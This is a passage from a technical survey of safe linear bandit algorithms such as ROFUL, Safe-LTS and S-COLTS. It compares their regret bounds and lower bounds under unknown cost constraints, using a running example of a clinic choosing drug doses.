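The saving comes from a narrower confidence interval. Within a phase, the learner's choices depend on which actions it has played but not on the rewards or costs it has just observed. If the noise is independent from round to round, which ROFUL doesn't require, the error of the estimate in a fixed direction is a weighted sum of independent terms. The radius β_t, which grows like √d, can then be replaced by

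β = σ √( 2 log(4kJ/δ) ) + √λ · S,

where J is the number of phases. One interval per direction is enough, because halving an action halves both its estimation error and its width. The number of directions therefore enters only through a logarithm.

The learner has to drop directions more carefully than in an ordinary bandit. At the start, the clinic with three directions can certify a distance of 0.4 in each. Raising A alone earns 0.40 at that distance, while the direction of x* earns 0.35. A learner that compared these rewards directly could drop the best direction before finding out that it can safely go much farther that way. Safe-PE therefore adds an allowance to each direction's estimated reward for the distance it hasn't yet certified, proportional to S/τ times the width, and drops the direction only if the total is still too low.

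Safe-PE's regret bound is of order √(dT)/τ², up to logarithmic factors. ROFUL's bound has an extra factor of √d but one fewer factor of 1/τ. Safe-PE has the extra 1/τ because its proof uses widths from earlier phases, when the certified actions may have been shorter by a factor of up to S/τ. Its advantage in d also depends on the number of directions, k. With 2d directions, log k is small, but if the directions point to all 2^d corners of a cube, log k is proportional to d and the bound grows as d√T in d and T, like ROFUL's.

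Safe-PE's theorem is much too loose to be useful for the clinic. Its constant in front of β is 800, compared with ROFUL's 10 in front of β_T. With the clinic's noise level and a million rounds, Safe-PE's narrower interval would offset the larger constant only if d were in the tens of thousands.

### Convex limits on several linked costs

The same approach works when several costs must satisfy a joint limit. Suppose the two drugs affect both the liver and the kidneys, and doctors will accept more harm to one organ only if there is less to the other. They might require the liver toxicity c₁ and the kidney toxicity c₂ to satisfy √(c₁² + c₂²) ≤ 0.4.

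In the general version, which Hutchinson and colleagues call linked convex constraints, each action has n costs, each with its own unknown vector. The list of costs must lie in a known convex set G, which contains a ball of radius r around the origin. The learner's uncertainty about an action's costs is now a box around the estimate instead of an interval. An action belongs to the optimistic set if its box touches G, and to the certified set if its box lies entirely inside G.

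ROFUL again chooses a target from the optimistic set and scales it back until it is certified. To bound the scaling factor, the proof uses a fact about convex sets. Shrinking a point of G towards the origin by a factor α leaves room around it for a ball of radius (1 − α)r. The learner has to shrink the target until its box fits into that ball. The corners of a box in n dimensions are √n times as far from its centre as its sides, so the bound becomes

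γ_t ≥ 1 − 2√n · w_t(x_t)/r.

The rest of the proof is almost the same, and the leading constant in the regret bound becomes 2√n (S_θ + S_μ)/r. For the clinic with the joint limit on two organs, r is 0.4 and the constant is about 14, compared with 10 for a single cost. The same extension works for GenOP and Safe-PE. GenOP's constant becomes 2 + 2√n S_θ/r, and Safe-PE's becomes a multiple of n/r² plus a fixed number.

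If each cost has its own limit, the factor √n is unnecessary, because the learner can test the costs one at a time, as LC-LUCB does.

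## How does Thompson sampling work under a safety constraint?

Thompson sampling explores by acting on a random draw of the reward vector instead of adding a bonus. Under a safety constraint, the learner can randomise only the rewards and choose from the certified set, or it can also draw random costs and make the resulting action safe afterwards. Moradipari and colleagues randomise only the rewards in Safe Linear Thompson Sampling (Safe-LTS), while Gangrade and Saligrama randomise both in Scaling Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling (S-COLTS).

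### Safe-LTS

Safe-LTS assumes that the origin is safe, so x0 = 0 and the safety margin is τ. In each round the learner does the following:

1. It computes the estimates of θ* and μ* and the certified set, exactly as LC-LUCB does when x0 is the origin.
2. It draws a random vector η_t and forms the sampled reward vector θ̃_t = θ̂_t + β_t V_t^(−1/2) η_t.
3. It plays the certified action x with the highest sampled reward, ⟨x, θ̃_t⟩.
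4. It observes the reward and the cost.

The draw affects only how the learner ranks certified actions, so the algorithm is safe whatever the noise.

The stuck learner from the earlier example knows nothing about drug B, and UCB on the certified set would never try it. Suppose the learner instead uses ordinary Thompson sampling noise, in which η_t is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. The sampled reward per unit of drug B then has a standard deviation of 1.43. If η_t = (0, 1), the sampled reward vector is (0.9, 1.43), and the best certified action is (0.18, 0.18). This action has a cost of 0.25 and loses 0.69 compared with x*, but it gives the learner its first data on drug B.

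Ordinary noise therefore gets the learner out of this trap. It is harder to prove that ordinary noise keeps regret low in general.

### Why the proof needs more noise

The standard proof for Thompson sampling requires a fixed chance of an optimistic draw in every round. A draw is optimistic if some available action has a sampled reward of at least r*, the true reward of x*.

Let w be the confidence width of x*, and let u be the unit vector in the direction of V_t^(−1/2) x*. The sampled reward of x* is

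⟨x*, θ̃_t⟩ = ⟨x*, θ̂_t⟩ + w⟨u, η_t⟩.

The estimate ⟨x*, θ̂_t⟩ may be too low by w. Without a safety constraint, the draw is optimistic if the noise makes up for this error, which happens when ⟨u, η_t⟩ ≥ 1. A standard normal variable is at least 1 with probability 16%.

Under the constraint, x* may lie outside the certified set, and then the learner can't play it however good it looks. The proof for Safe-LTS shrinks x* towards the origin until it is certified. As in the analysis of Safe-LUCB, the action αx* with α = τ/(τ + 2w) always passes the cost test. The draw is therefore optimistic if α⟨x*, θ̃_t⟩ ≥ r*, or equivalently

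⟨x*, θ̃_t⟩ ≥ (1 + 2w/τ) r*.

The left side is at least r* − w + w⟨u, η_t⟩, so it is enough that

w⟨u, η_t⟩ ≥ w + 2w r*/τ.

The width cancels, as it did in the proof for LC-LUCB. The learner doesn't know r*, but it knows that no reward exceeds LS. This gives the condition that Moradipari and colleagues impose on the noise. For some fixed p > 0 and every unit vector u,

⟨u, η_t⟩ ≥ 1 + (2/τ)LS with probability at least p.

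This requirement is called an anti-concentration condition because it prevents the noise from concentrating too close to zero. A second condition limits the length of η_t so that the noise doesn't outweigh the data.

In the running example, the threshold is 1 + 2/0.4 = 6, the same as LC-LUCB's inflation factor. Ordinary standard normal noise exceeds 6 with probability p of about 10⁻⁹. This meets the condition, but the regret bound is proportional to 1/p, so it would be too large to be useful. Multiplying the noise by 6 restores the probability to 16%.

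How much of this extra noise the learner needs depends on its data and the shape of the action set. For example, suppose the learner has played 1,000 actions on the circle of radius 0.4 and its estimates are exact. If the clinic's protocol allows only the three directions considered earlier, a draw with ordinary noise has about a 1.5% chance of being optimistic. The chance would be at least 50% if the learner were free to play x*. On the full disc it is at least 27%, because the learner can play the certified action (0.77, −0.64), which already has a reward of 0.77, so a small favorable perturbation is enough to make it look as good as x*.

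More noise also makes the learner's choices more extreme. With the noise multiplied by 6, the draw η_t = (0, 1) leads the stuck learner to play (−0.78, 0.63), one of the two actions that tied under LC-LUCB. The loss in that round rises from 0.69 to 1.65.

### The regret of Safe-LTS

The loss in a round again splits into two parts:

⟨x* − x_t, θ*⟩ = [r* − ⟨x_t, θ̃_t⟩] + [⟨x_t, θ̃_t⟩ − ⟨x_t, θ*⟩].

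The second bracket is the error in the sampled reward of x_t and is at most a multiple of that action's width. The first bracket can be positive only if the draw isn't optimistic.

We can bound the first bracket by comparing the actual draw θ̃_t with an optimistic draw θ′ that the learner could have made in the same round. Let x′ be the certified action that θ′ would have selected. Its reward under θ′ is at least r*. Under the actual draw, its reward is at most ⟨x_t, θ̃_t⟩, because the learner chose x_t when it could have played x′. The first bracket is therefore at most ⟨x′, θ′ − θ̃_t⟩, which is again a multiple of a width, this time that of x′.

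The learner didn't play x′, but it makes an optimistic draw with probability at least p. The average width of actions like x′ is therefore at most 1/p times the average width of the actions the learner plays. The elliptical potential lemma bounds the sum of the played actions' widths.

Moradipari and colleagues obtain a regret of order

d^(3/2) √(log d) · √T · (log T)^(3/2),

which matches the known rate for Thompson sampling without a safety constraint. The constraint affects only the constant in front, which is proportional to 1 + (2/τ)LS because the noise is.

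The extra √d compared with UCB comes from choosing the action after the draw. For an action fixed in advance, the noise changes the sampled reward by about one width. But the learner tends to pick an action whose sampled reward the noise has increased. The noise vector has length about √d, so it can change the chosen action's sampled reward by about √d widths. Kitamura and colleagues trace the extra √d in their variant of Thompson sampling to the same dependence between the draw and the action. They also consider taking the largest of many random perturbations, which approaches UCB as the number of perturbations grows, but they have no regret bound for a finite number.

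The explicit bound is too large to be useful for the clinic. Even without its smaller terms, the argument above gives a bound of nearly 6 million over a million rounds, while a learner that never left the standard combination would lose 870,000. Abeille and colleagues consider this kind of proof overly conservative because it leaves out what the learner finds out in rounds without an optimistic draw. Their own proof includes that information, but it doesn't cover sets with corners, such as the clinic's safe set.

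### S-COLTS

S-COLTS samples a cost vector as well as a reward vector. The learner treats both samples as the true vectors and finds the best action that would be safe under them. This action is only a target, like the one in ROFUL, and the learner scales it back before playing it.

When the safe action is the origin, each round goes as follows:

1. The learner draws a random vector ζ_t and forms the samples θ̃_t = θ̂_t + β_t V_t^(−1/2) ζ_t and μ̃_t = μ̂_t − β_t V_t^(−1/2) ζ_t.
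2. It finds the target y_t, the action that maximises ⟨x, θ̃_t⟩ among all available actions with ⟨x, μ̃_t⟩ ≤ τ.
3. It finds the largest fraction ρ_t, up to 1, for which ρ_t y_t passes the usual cost test.
4. It plays x_t = ρ_t y_t and observes the reward and the cost.

The same vector ζ_t appears in both samples, with opposite signs. If there are several limits, the learner subtracts the same noise from every cost vector. Gangrade and Saligrama draw ζ_t uniformly from the sphere of radius √(3d).

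The sampled limit in step 2 is linear in x, whereas the certified set has a curved boundary, so computing the target takes less computation than finding Safe-LTS's action. Safety depends only on step 3, so the noise can be any size. Two variants, E-COLTS and R-COLTS, omit the scaling and allow some violations.

For comparison with Safe-LTS, suppose the stuck learner draws ζ_t = (0, 1). The sampled reward vector is again (0.9, 1.43), but the sampled cost vector is (0.72, −1.43), as if drug B reduced toxicity. The target is (0.53, 0.85), which has a true cost of 0.93, more than twice the limit. Its highest plausible cost is 1.62, so the learner scales it back to a quarter of its length and plays (0.13, 0.21). This action has a true cost of 0.23, and its expected reward is 0.74 lower than that of x*.

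As in ROFUL, the scaling factor approaches 1 as the learner finds out more about the target. The target satisfies the sampled limit, and the sampled cost of an action differs from its estimated cost by at most √(3d) widths. The highest plausible cost of the target is therefore at most τ + W_t(y_t), where

W_t(x) = (1 + √(3d)) β_t √(xᵀ V_t⁻¹ x)

is an enlarged width. It follows that

ρ_t ≥ τ / (τ + W_t(y_t)).

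### When the safe action is not the origin

If the origin is an available action, step 2 always has a solution, because the origin has zero cost under any sampled cost vector. If it isn't available, even a safe action could have a sampled cost above the limit, and with a bad enough draw, no available action satisfies the sampled constraint. S-COLTS prevents this by learning about x0 first.

As described earlier, the learner first plays x0 until its lower bound on the distance to each limit is at least half its upper bound. For noise with σ = 1 and m limits, these bounds lie

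√( 4 log( m(1 + log t)/δ ) / t )

below and above the average measured distance after t plays. With high probability, the smallest lower bound when the learner stops, Γ₀, is between half the safety margin and the whole margin.

From then on, the learner plays x0 whenever W_t(x0) exceeds Γ₀/3. In all other rounds, the sampled cost of x0 is below the limit by at least two-thirds of the margin, so step 2 has a solution. The learner then scales the target back towards x0 and plays x0 + ρ_t(y_t − x0).

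This can take a very long time when the margin is small. For the clinic starting from (0.45, 0) with an unknown margin of 0.04, the learner has to play x0 between about 166,000 and 685,000 times, depending on Γ₀, before it tries anything else. Pacchiano and colleagues' method needs at most about 2,900 plays to estimate the same margin. S-COLTS needs so many more because x0 has to satisfy the sampled limit for every possible draw, and the draws can be several widths from the estimate. A clinic that knew r0 and c0 could measure all actions, rewards and costs relative to x0 and skip both steps.

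### One noise vector for rewards and costs

In Safe-LTS, the reward noise has to make up for x* being missing from the certified set. S-COLTS also changes the limit at random, so some draws allow x* itself as a target. The noise then needs to reach a threshold of 1 instead of 6.

To see this, let w and u be the width and unit vector of x* as before, and suppose that ⟨u, ζ_t⟩ ≥ 1. The estimated reward of x* may be too low by w, but the noise adds at least w. Its estimated cost may be too high by w, but the noise subtracts at least w. Therefore

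⟨x*, θ̃_t⟩ ≥ r* and ⟨x*, μ̃_t⟩ ≤ ⟨x*, μ*⟩ ≤ τ.

Under this draw, x* satisfies the sampled limit, and its sampled reward is at least as high as its true reward. Gangrade and Saligrama call such a draw locally optimistic. With the noise they use, the probability of a locally optimistic draw is about 37% in two dimensions and above 28% in any dimension.

One favourable ζ_t is enough for any number of limits, because x* has the same width in every cost test. As with LC-LUCB, the number of limits matters only through the confidence level.

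Drawing separate noise for the reward and for each cost requires every draw to be favourable at the same time. This becomes less likely as limits are added, because the noise for each one could exclude x*. With the least favourable estimates, each draw for the clinic has a 37% chance of being favourable. The chance that all of them are is 13% with one limit and about 0.004% with nine.

Gangrade and Saligrama tested this on a two-dimensional problem where the limits form a regular polygon with the best safe action at one corner. As the number of limits rose from 10 to 1,000, the frequency of locally optimistic draws hardly changed with shared noise but fell exponentially with separate noise.

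Separate noise may still work better than this suggests. The sampled problem can have a best value of at least r* even when the noise has excluded x*, because another action may look good enough. In the polygon problem, such draws were less frequent than with shared noise, but their frequency stayed stable as the number of limits grew. In a problem with nine dimensions and nine limits, which Gangrade and Saligrama ran without the scaling step, separate noise led to about three times the regret of shared noise but less violation. It behaved like smaller shared noise. Nobody has proved a useful regret bound for separate noise.

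### Looking back to the last informative round

The proof for Safe-LTS compares two draws in the same round, which works because the actions for both come from the same certified set. In S-COLTS each draw has its own limit, so the action selected under one draw may not be allowed under another.

Abeille and Lazaric's proof for unconstrained Thompson sampling relies on the best achievable value being a convex function of the sampled parameters. This convexity also fails when the costs are random. Suppose the learner chooses a dose x between 0 and 1, earns x, and must keep ax at or below 0.4. The best value is 1 for a = 0 and 0.5 for a = 0.8, which average to 0.75. At the midpoint, a = 0.4, the best value is 1, but a convex function could be at most 0.75 there.

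Gangrade and Saligrama therefore compare each round with an earlier one. Write loss(x) for ⟨x* − x, θ*⟩, and call a round informative if its target satisfies

loss(y_t) ≤ W_t(y_t).

The literature calls such a target unsaturated. Either it is nearly as good as x*, or the learner is still quite unsure about it.

Every locally optimistic draw leads to an informative round. Suppose the loss of an action a is greater than W_t(a). The sampled reward of a is below r*, because it exceeds the true reward by at most W_t(a). Under such a draw, x* satisfies the sampled limit and has a sampled reward of at least r*, so a can't be the target. Each round is therefore informative with probability at least 28%, and the average wait for the next informative round is at most 3.6 rounds.

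Now take a round t that isn't informative, and let s be the last informative round before it. With the origin as the safe action, the argument has four steps:

1. The old target y_s satisfied the limit sampled in round s, so its true cost is at most τ + W_s(y_s). Its sampled cost in round t is at most τ + W_s(y_s) + W_t(y_s).
2. Shrinking y_s by the factor σ = τ/(τ + W_s(y_s) + W_t(y_s)) therefore makes it satisfy the limit sampled in round t. The learner doesn't do this. It happens only in the proof.
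3. The learner preferred y_t to σy_s in round t, so the sampled reward of y_t is at least as high. Returning from sampled to true rewards gives loss(y_t) ≤ loss(σy_s) + W_t(y_t) + W_t(σy_s).
4. Because rewards are linear, loss(σy_s) = σ loss(y_s) + (1 − σ)(r* − r0). The first term is at most σW_s(y_s), because round s was informative. The second is the price of shrinking y_s, and 1 − σ equals σ(W_s(y_s) + W_t(y_s))/τ.

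Every term on the right is now a width, sometimes multiplied by (r* − r0)/τ. These are the widths of targets, and the elliptical potential lemma covers only actions the learner played. But σ is no larger than ρ_s, the fraction the learner used in round s, so σW_s(y_s) is at most W_s(x_s). The width of y_s is also no larger in round t than in round s, apart from the slow growth of β_t, because more data can't make the learner less certain.

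Scaling back y_t adds another loss of (1 − ρ_t)(r* − r0), which the proof bounds in the same way. For a general safe action, Gangrade and Saligrama arrive at

loss(x_t) ≤ 8 (1 + (r* − r0)/(τ − c0)) · [ W_t(x_t) + (1 + β_t/β_s) W_s(x_s) ].

Summing over rounds counts the width from an informative round once for every round whose bound uses it. A width is counted many times only when the next informative round comes much later, which is rare because each round has a fixed chance of being informative, whatever happened before. With high probability, the repeated counting increases the sum by at most a constant factor, plus a small additive term. The elliptical potential lemma bounds the sum without the repeats.

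Gangrade and Saligrama also give a proof based on optimism, which compares two draws in the same round and shrinks one of the targets to fit the other's limit. The main term of the resulting bound has the same order in d and T, but it contains 1/(τ − c0) in place of (r* − r0)/(τ − c0), so it doesn't improve when the safe action is close to the best one. The bound also has an extra term of order d⁵/(τ − c0)⁴.

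### The regret of S-COLTS

The theorem assumes a convex action set, actions and unknown vectors of length at most 1, and noise with σ = 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, S-COLTS violates no limit in any round, and for every T its regret is at most

(1 + (r* − r0)/(τ − c0)) · Õ(√(d³T)) + (r* − r0)/(τ − c0) · Õ(d²/(τ − c0)).

The symbol Õ means "of this order, up to logarithmic factors". If there are several limits, τ − c0 is the smallest safety margin.

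The first term comes from the look-back argument. The second comes from the rounds in which the learner plays x0 to learn about it. The number of these rounds is on the order of d²/(τ − c0)², and each loses r* − r0. The second term grows only logarithmically with T, but it contains the inverse square of the margin, so it can be the larger of the two for a long time. For the clinic that starts from (0.45, 0), these rounds alone lose between about 70,000 and 290,000. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner would play only x0.

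S-COLTS's bound depends on r* − r0, the true difference in reward between the best safe action and the known one, whereas Safe-LTS's depends on LS, an upper limit on all rewards. As with ROFUL, the learner doesn't need to know this difference. However, the constants in the S-COLTS proof are larger. For the clinic that starts from the standard combination, they give a bound of about 37 million over a million rounds.

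The action set only needs to be star-convex around x0, rather than convex, because both the algorithm and the proof only scale actions towards x0. The learner must still be able to find the best target in the set. Gangrade and Saligrama give the example of several treatments, each with an adjustable dose. These form segments that meet at a dose of zero, and the learner can search them one at a time.

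The problem is harder when patients differ. The theorem extends to this case if the same action is safe for every patient by at least a known positive margin and the learner can still mix its target with that action. Gangrade and Saligrama consider such an action unrealistic. A clinic is more likely to know a safe treatment for each patient, with a margin that varies between patients. The learner can't estimate a new patient's margin by treating that patient repeatedly, so it can't determine how far to scale back its target.

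## How does regret depend on the safety margin, the dimension and the number of rounds?

For large T, almost all the regret bounds above are the product of a margin factor, a power of d and √T, up to logarithmic factors. The exception is the bound for Safe-LUCB when the slack at the optimum is not known, which grows as T^(2/3). In the table, S = L = 1 and the learner observes costs. The slack at the optimum is s, and g is the reward gap between the best direction and the next best.

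| Algorithm | Extra assumptions | Margin factor | Dimension | Rounds | Additional term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-LUCB | s known and positive | none | d | √T | d²/(τ²s²) |
| Safe-LUCB | none | 1/τ^(4/3) | d^(2/3) | T^(2/3) | d√T |
| LC-LUCB | set star-convex around x0 | 1 + (1 − r0)/(τ − c0) | d | √T | (1 − r0)/(τ − c0)² if r0 and c0 are unknown |
| ROFUL | safe action at the origin | 1/τ | d | √T | none |
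| PD-ROFUL | g known and positive | 1/τ | none | √T | d²/(τ²g) |
| Safe-PE | few directions, independent noise | 1/τ² | √d | √T | none |
| Safe-LTS | convex set, safe action at the origin | 1 + 1/τ | d^(3/2) | √T | none |
| S-COLTS | convex set | 1 + (r* − r0)/(τ − c0) | d^(3/2) | √T | (r* − r0)d²/(τ − c0)² |

Halving the safety margin doubles ROFUL's bound, multiplies the general Safe-LUCB bound by about 2.5 and quadruples Safe-PE's bound. Quadrupling the number of rounds T doubles the √T bounds and multiplies the T^(2/3) bound by about 2.5.

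### Why the margin still matters and the slack does not

In the 2019 analysis of Safe-LUCB, the slack at the optimum x* determines the regret rate, because the algorithm has to certify x* as safe. Later proofs use a shortened version of x* or of another target, so they give √T regret even with no slack, provided the learner observes costs.

Regret depends on the safety margin, τ − c0, because actions that might be unsafe are shortened towards x0. An action that might exceed the safety limit by w has to move about w/(τ − c0) of the way to x0, and it loses roughly that fraction of its reward advantage over x0.

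### When the learner sees only rewards

Slack still matters in Amani and colleagues' original setting, where the learner sees only rewards and knows a matrix B with μ* = Bᵀθ*. Without slack, Safe-LUCB guarantees only regret of order T^(2/3). Pacchiano and colleagues improve this to √T in some special cases, including when B is the identity matrix and the action sets are convex.

A small example shows that T^(2/3) is the best possible rate for some matrices. Suppose the actions form the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the reward vector is θ* = (0.8, −0.3). The matrix B rotates vectors by a right angle, so the cost is 0.3x₁ + 0.8x₂. If the cost can be at most 0.15, the best safe action is (0.5, 0).

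The learner knows B but not θ*. While it plays only actions with x₂ = 0, it can learn about the 0.8 in θ* from its rewards, but not about the second entry, −0.3, which determines how far it can safely go. If that entry were −0.3 − ε, the farthest safe action would be shorter by about 1.7ε. A learner that can't rule this out has to stop at the shorter action, and it loses about 1.3ε in reward per round.

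To rule it out, the learner has to play actions with x₂ above zero, which earn less. This takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds, and each loses a roughly constant amount. The regret is therefore at least on the order of min(1/ε², εT), which is T^(2/3) when ε = T^(−1/3).

If the learner also observed costs, playing (0.4, 0) would reveal the 0.3 directly. The learner could then explore using the same actions it would play to do well, so √T regret would be possible.

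### How much reward a unit of room is worth

Uncertainty about the constraint acts like a slightly lower safety limit. The regret this adds depends on how much reward the learner loses per unit decrease in the limit, which economists call the shadow price.

In the running example, lowering the limit from 0.40 to 0.39 reduces the best safe reward by about 0.0054, so the shadow price is about 0.54 units of reward per unit of toxicity. If the clinic's protocol allows only the three directions considered earlier, the shadow price is 0.87/0.4, or about 2.2. It is lower on the full disc because the clinic can respond to the lower limit by cutting drug B a little further, whereas with three directions it can only take a shorter step towards x*.

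Whatever the shape of the action set, the shadow price can't exceed

(r* − r0)/(τ − c0)

as long as the learner can shorten x* towards x0. This is the ratio in S-COLTS's bound, while LC-LUCB's bound has 1 in place of r*. The difference is large when the safe action is already good:

| Known safe action | Margin | (r* − r0)/(τ − c0) | (1 − r0)/(τ − c0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the standard combination | 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
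| (0.45, 0), more A | 0.04 | 10.5 | 13.8 |
| 90% of the way to x* | 0.04 | 2.2 | 5.4 |
| 99% of the way to x* | 0.004 | 2.2 | 34.7 |

A small margin therefore does not always make the problem hard. The second and third safe actions have the same margin, but the third lies close to the constraint in the direction that increases reward, so it has little reward left to gain. The main term of S-COLTS's regret bound accounts for this difference. The additional term still grows as the margin shrinks, because the learner must measure the margin before using it.

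The shape of the safe set matters in a similar way. Suppose two limits, with cost vectors of length 1, meet at x* and the reward increases straight towards that corner. To gain room w under both limits, the learner must move back w/sin(φ/2) from x*, where φ is the angle of the corner. This distance is 1.4w for a right angle and 5.8w for an angle of 20 degrees. A safe action inside a narrow corner also has a small margin relative to its distance from x*, so the ratio above accounts for the sharpness of the corner.

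For linked convex constraints, where several costs must jointly lie in a convex set G, the regret bound of Hutchinson and colleagues depends on G only through the number of costs and the radius of a ball that fits inside G. A round set and one with sharp corners get the same bound if both quantities match. G affects the constant in the bound but not its √T rate.

### A lower bound that contains the margin

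Upper bounds describe particular algorithms. To find out what no algorithm can avoid, Pacchiano and colleagues prove a lower bound. Let M be the larger of

d√T/(8e²) and (1 − r0)/(21(τ − c0)²).

If T is at least d − 1 and at least 168eM/(1 − r0), then for every algorithm there is a pair of vectors θ* and μ* on which its regret is at least M.

For d = 2, r0 = 0.5, a margin of 0.01 and a million rounds, the unconstrained term is about 34 and the margin term about 238. The theorem requires at least 217,000 rounds here, so it applies. The margin term remains larger up to about 50 million rounds. With a margin of 0.1, the margin term would be 2.4.

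The unconstrained term is the known lower bound for ordinary linear bandits. For the margin term, the proof uses mixtures of a few arms:

- The known safe arm has reward r0 and costs exactly the margin less than the limit.
- A rewarding arm has reward 1 and exceeds the limit by twice the margin, so the learner can use it only in a mixture with the safe arm.
- An uncertain arm has a reward in between. It is either as costly as the rewarding arm or as cheap as the safe one.

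If the uncertain arm has the higher of its two possible costs, playing it is a waste, because it uses as much of the safety margin as the rewarding arm and earns 4(1 − r0)/7 less. If it has the lower cost, the learner should use it heavily. The two possible costs differ by three times the margin τ − c0, so with noise of standard deviation 1 the learner needs on the order of 1/(τ − c0)² plays to tell them apart. Multiplying this number of plays by the loss per play gives the order of the margin term.

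This test causes high regret because of the safety constraint. A learner that could violate the constraint would play the uncertain arm on its own and incur no regret, since that arm earns more than the best safe mixture.

The construction uses four arms, each with its own coordinate, so the proof covers only d ≥ 4, a condition missing from the theorem. With d = 4 in the example, the unconstrained term is 68 and the margin term is still larger.

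The theorem implies that a learner that must satisfy the safety constraint can have higher worst-case regret than an unconstrained one. Pacchiano and colleagues consider a safety margin of 1/(√d · T^(3/8)), where d is the dimension and T is the number of rounds, and a safe action with a reward of at most 1/2. A safe learner then has worst-case regret of order at least dT^(3/4), while an unconstrained learner can achieve regret of order d√T.

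### Does the inverse margin multiply √T?

LC-LUCB's upper bound on regret contains the factor √T/(τ − c0), where τ − c0 is the safety margin. The lower bound is the larger of a √T term and a 1/(τ − c0)² term. Ignoring d, constants and logarithms, the two bounds match when T is about 1/(τ − c0)². Both are then about T, so regret is proportional to the number of rounds.

The gap between the upper and lower bounds then widens, because the safety part of the upper bound keeps growing like √T while the margin term of the lower bound stays constant. Once the unconstrained term exceeds the margin term, the bounds differ by a factor of about (1 − r0)/(τ − c0), which is 50 in the example. Pacchiano and colleagues leave open whether the squared margin in their lower bound is optimal.

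Rescaling the single-direction example of Chen and colleagues closes most of the gap. Suppose the learner chooses a number x between 0 and 1 and earns 0.5 + 0.5x. The safe action x = 0 is 0.01 below the safety limit, and choosing x uses up ax of that margin, where a is either 0.020 or 0.021. The learner can safely choose x up to 0.5 if a = 0.020, but only up to 0.476 if a = 0.021.

With noise of standard deviation 1, a million measurements at x = 0.5 give a standard error of 0.002 for a. That is twice the difference between the two possible values, so the learner can't reliably tell them apart. To be safe when a = 0.021, it has to stay at or below 0.476 in almost every run. It must then do the same in most runs when a = 0.020, which loses 0.0119 per round, or about 11,900 in total.

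This is 50 times the margin term of the theorem for the same r0, margin and T. It also works for d = 2, with one coordinate for x and one that is constant. In general, the argument gives regret of about

(1 − r0)√T / (4(τ − c0))

once T is well above 1/(τ − c0)². So the inverse margin does have to multiply √T in the worst case.

The upper and lower bounds still differ in their dependence on the dimension. The lower bounds contain d√T and √T/(τ − c0) separately, while LC-LUCB's upper bound contains the product d√T/(τ − c0). The difference is small for two drugs, but it could be a factor of up to 100 for a problem with a hundred dimensions and a small margin.

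### Why regret can't be logarithmic when the limit binds

In some linear bandits, regret grows more slowly than √T. If the action set is a known polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners, then the best action is a corner. If that corner beats every other corner by a fixed gap, an ordinary learner soon stops choosing the wrong corners, and its regret grows only like log²T.

This advantage disappears when the limit is unknown. Chen and colleagues prove that every method has regret or total violation at least of order √T on some well-separated instance, meaning one where every wrong corner is worse or less safe than the best action by a fixed amount. The usual √T lower bounds for linear bandits don't cover such instances, because they rely on gaps that shrink like 1/√T.

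As in the rescaled example, the difficulty is finding the right corner. The learner may lose reward in every round if it stops at 0.476, but going on to 0.5 may break the limit in every round.

Under hard enforcement, the learner can't violate the constraint, so its regret must grow as √T, even on a polytope. Soft enforcement allows some violation, so a learner such as DOSS can keep its regret logarithmic while its total violation grows as √T.

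Gangrade and Saligrama attribute a stronger version to the 2024 paper by Gangrade, Chen and Saligrama, and list it as holding "no matter the instance". This can't hold for instances where the limit doesn't bind. If a were 0.005 in the rescaled example, x = 1 would be safe with slack. The learner could certify it within O(log T) rounds and would lose nothing afterwards. When the limit does bind, a method could still do well on one instance by guessing its solution in advance, but it would then fail on instances very close to that one.

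### √d, d and d^(3/2)

For a problem with 100 dimensions, the three powers of d in the √T bounds are 10, 100 and 1,000.

Safe-PE's √(dT) regret bound applies only to action sets with few directions. General action sets are harder, and no algorithm can avoid d√T regret on them in the worst case.

The regret bound's dependence on dimension rises from d to d^(3/2) when the algorithm is made computationally efficient. UCB methods for the safe problem must maximise a curved bonus over the certified set, which Gangrade and Saligrama describe as NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known or expected. One way around this is to replace the confidence ellipsoid for θ* with a polytope that contains it and has only 2d corners. In two dimensions, a parallelogram replaces an ellipse. The learner then solves one problem with a linear objective for each corner and takes the best answer.

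The polytope's corners extend beyond the ellipsoid by a factor of √d. The reward bonus can grow by the same factor, which raises the regret bound from d√T to d^(3/2)√T. Thompson sampling also adds a factor of √d to the bound, but it solves only one optimization problem per round.

LC-LUCB avoids this trade-off when the actions form a moderate number of segments that start at the safe action, since it can search the segments one by one and keep its d√T bound. Nobody has proved that an efficient algorithm for general convex sets must have the extra factor of √d in its regret.

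### What quantum queries change

All these rates assume that each round returns one noisy measurement. Zhang and colleagues study the case where a reversible quantum circuit produces the rewards and costs, and the learner can run it forwards and backwards without measuring every result. Their example is reading out a quantum bit, where the learner tunes the readout to report the right value while limiting the chance of pushing the device into a higher energy level.

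With such access, the learner can estimate an average to accuracy 1/n with about n queries, compared with about n² ordinary measurements. Zhang and colleagues use this in QRS-COLTS, a version of S-COLTS that works in stages. In each stage, the learner commits to one safe action and estimates that action's reward and costs to an accuracy 1/n that matches its current uncertainty about the action.

The loss per query in a stage is also of order 1/n, apart from factors that depend on the margin and d. The total loss over a stage of n queries is therefore roughly constant, whatever n is. With ordinary measurements, the same stage would take n² rounds and have a loss of order n. T queries contain only about d log T stages, because each stage increases the determinant of the learner's information matrix by at least a constant factor.

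The regret of QRS-COLTS is of order

√(m + 1) · d² · (log T)^(3/2) · (1 + (r* − r0)/(τ − c0)),

up to further logarithmic factors, where m is the number of limits and τ − c0 is the smallest margin. With high probability, every action it queries is safe. Quantum access replaces √T with a power of log T, but the margin enters through exactly the same ratio as in S-COLTS.

S-COLTS needs on the order of 1/(τ − c0)² plays of the safe action to measure the margin, while QRS-COLTS needs on the order of 1/(τ − c0) queries.

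Some cost of this kind is unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues construct two instances with d = 2, one limit and the same margin of at most 1/8. In one, the cost is the same for every action. In the other, it rises above the limit as the learner moves away from the safe action. Any learner that is safe with probability at least 3/4 on both instances has, with probability at least 1/2, a regret on the harmless one of at least

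(r* − r0)/2 × min(T, 1 + ⌊1/(12(τ − c0))⌋).

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. For a margin of 0.01 and r* − r0 = 0.5, this is 2.25. The bound holds even if the learner knows the margin exactly. It is still unknown whether the inverse margin must also multiply the terms in d and log T, as it does in the upper bound.

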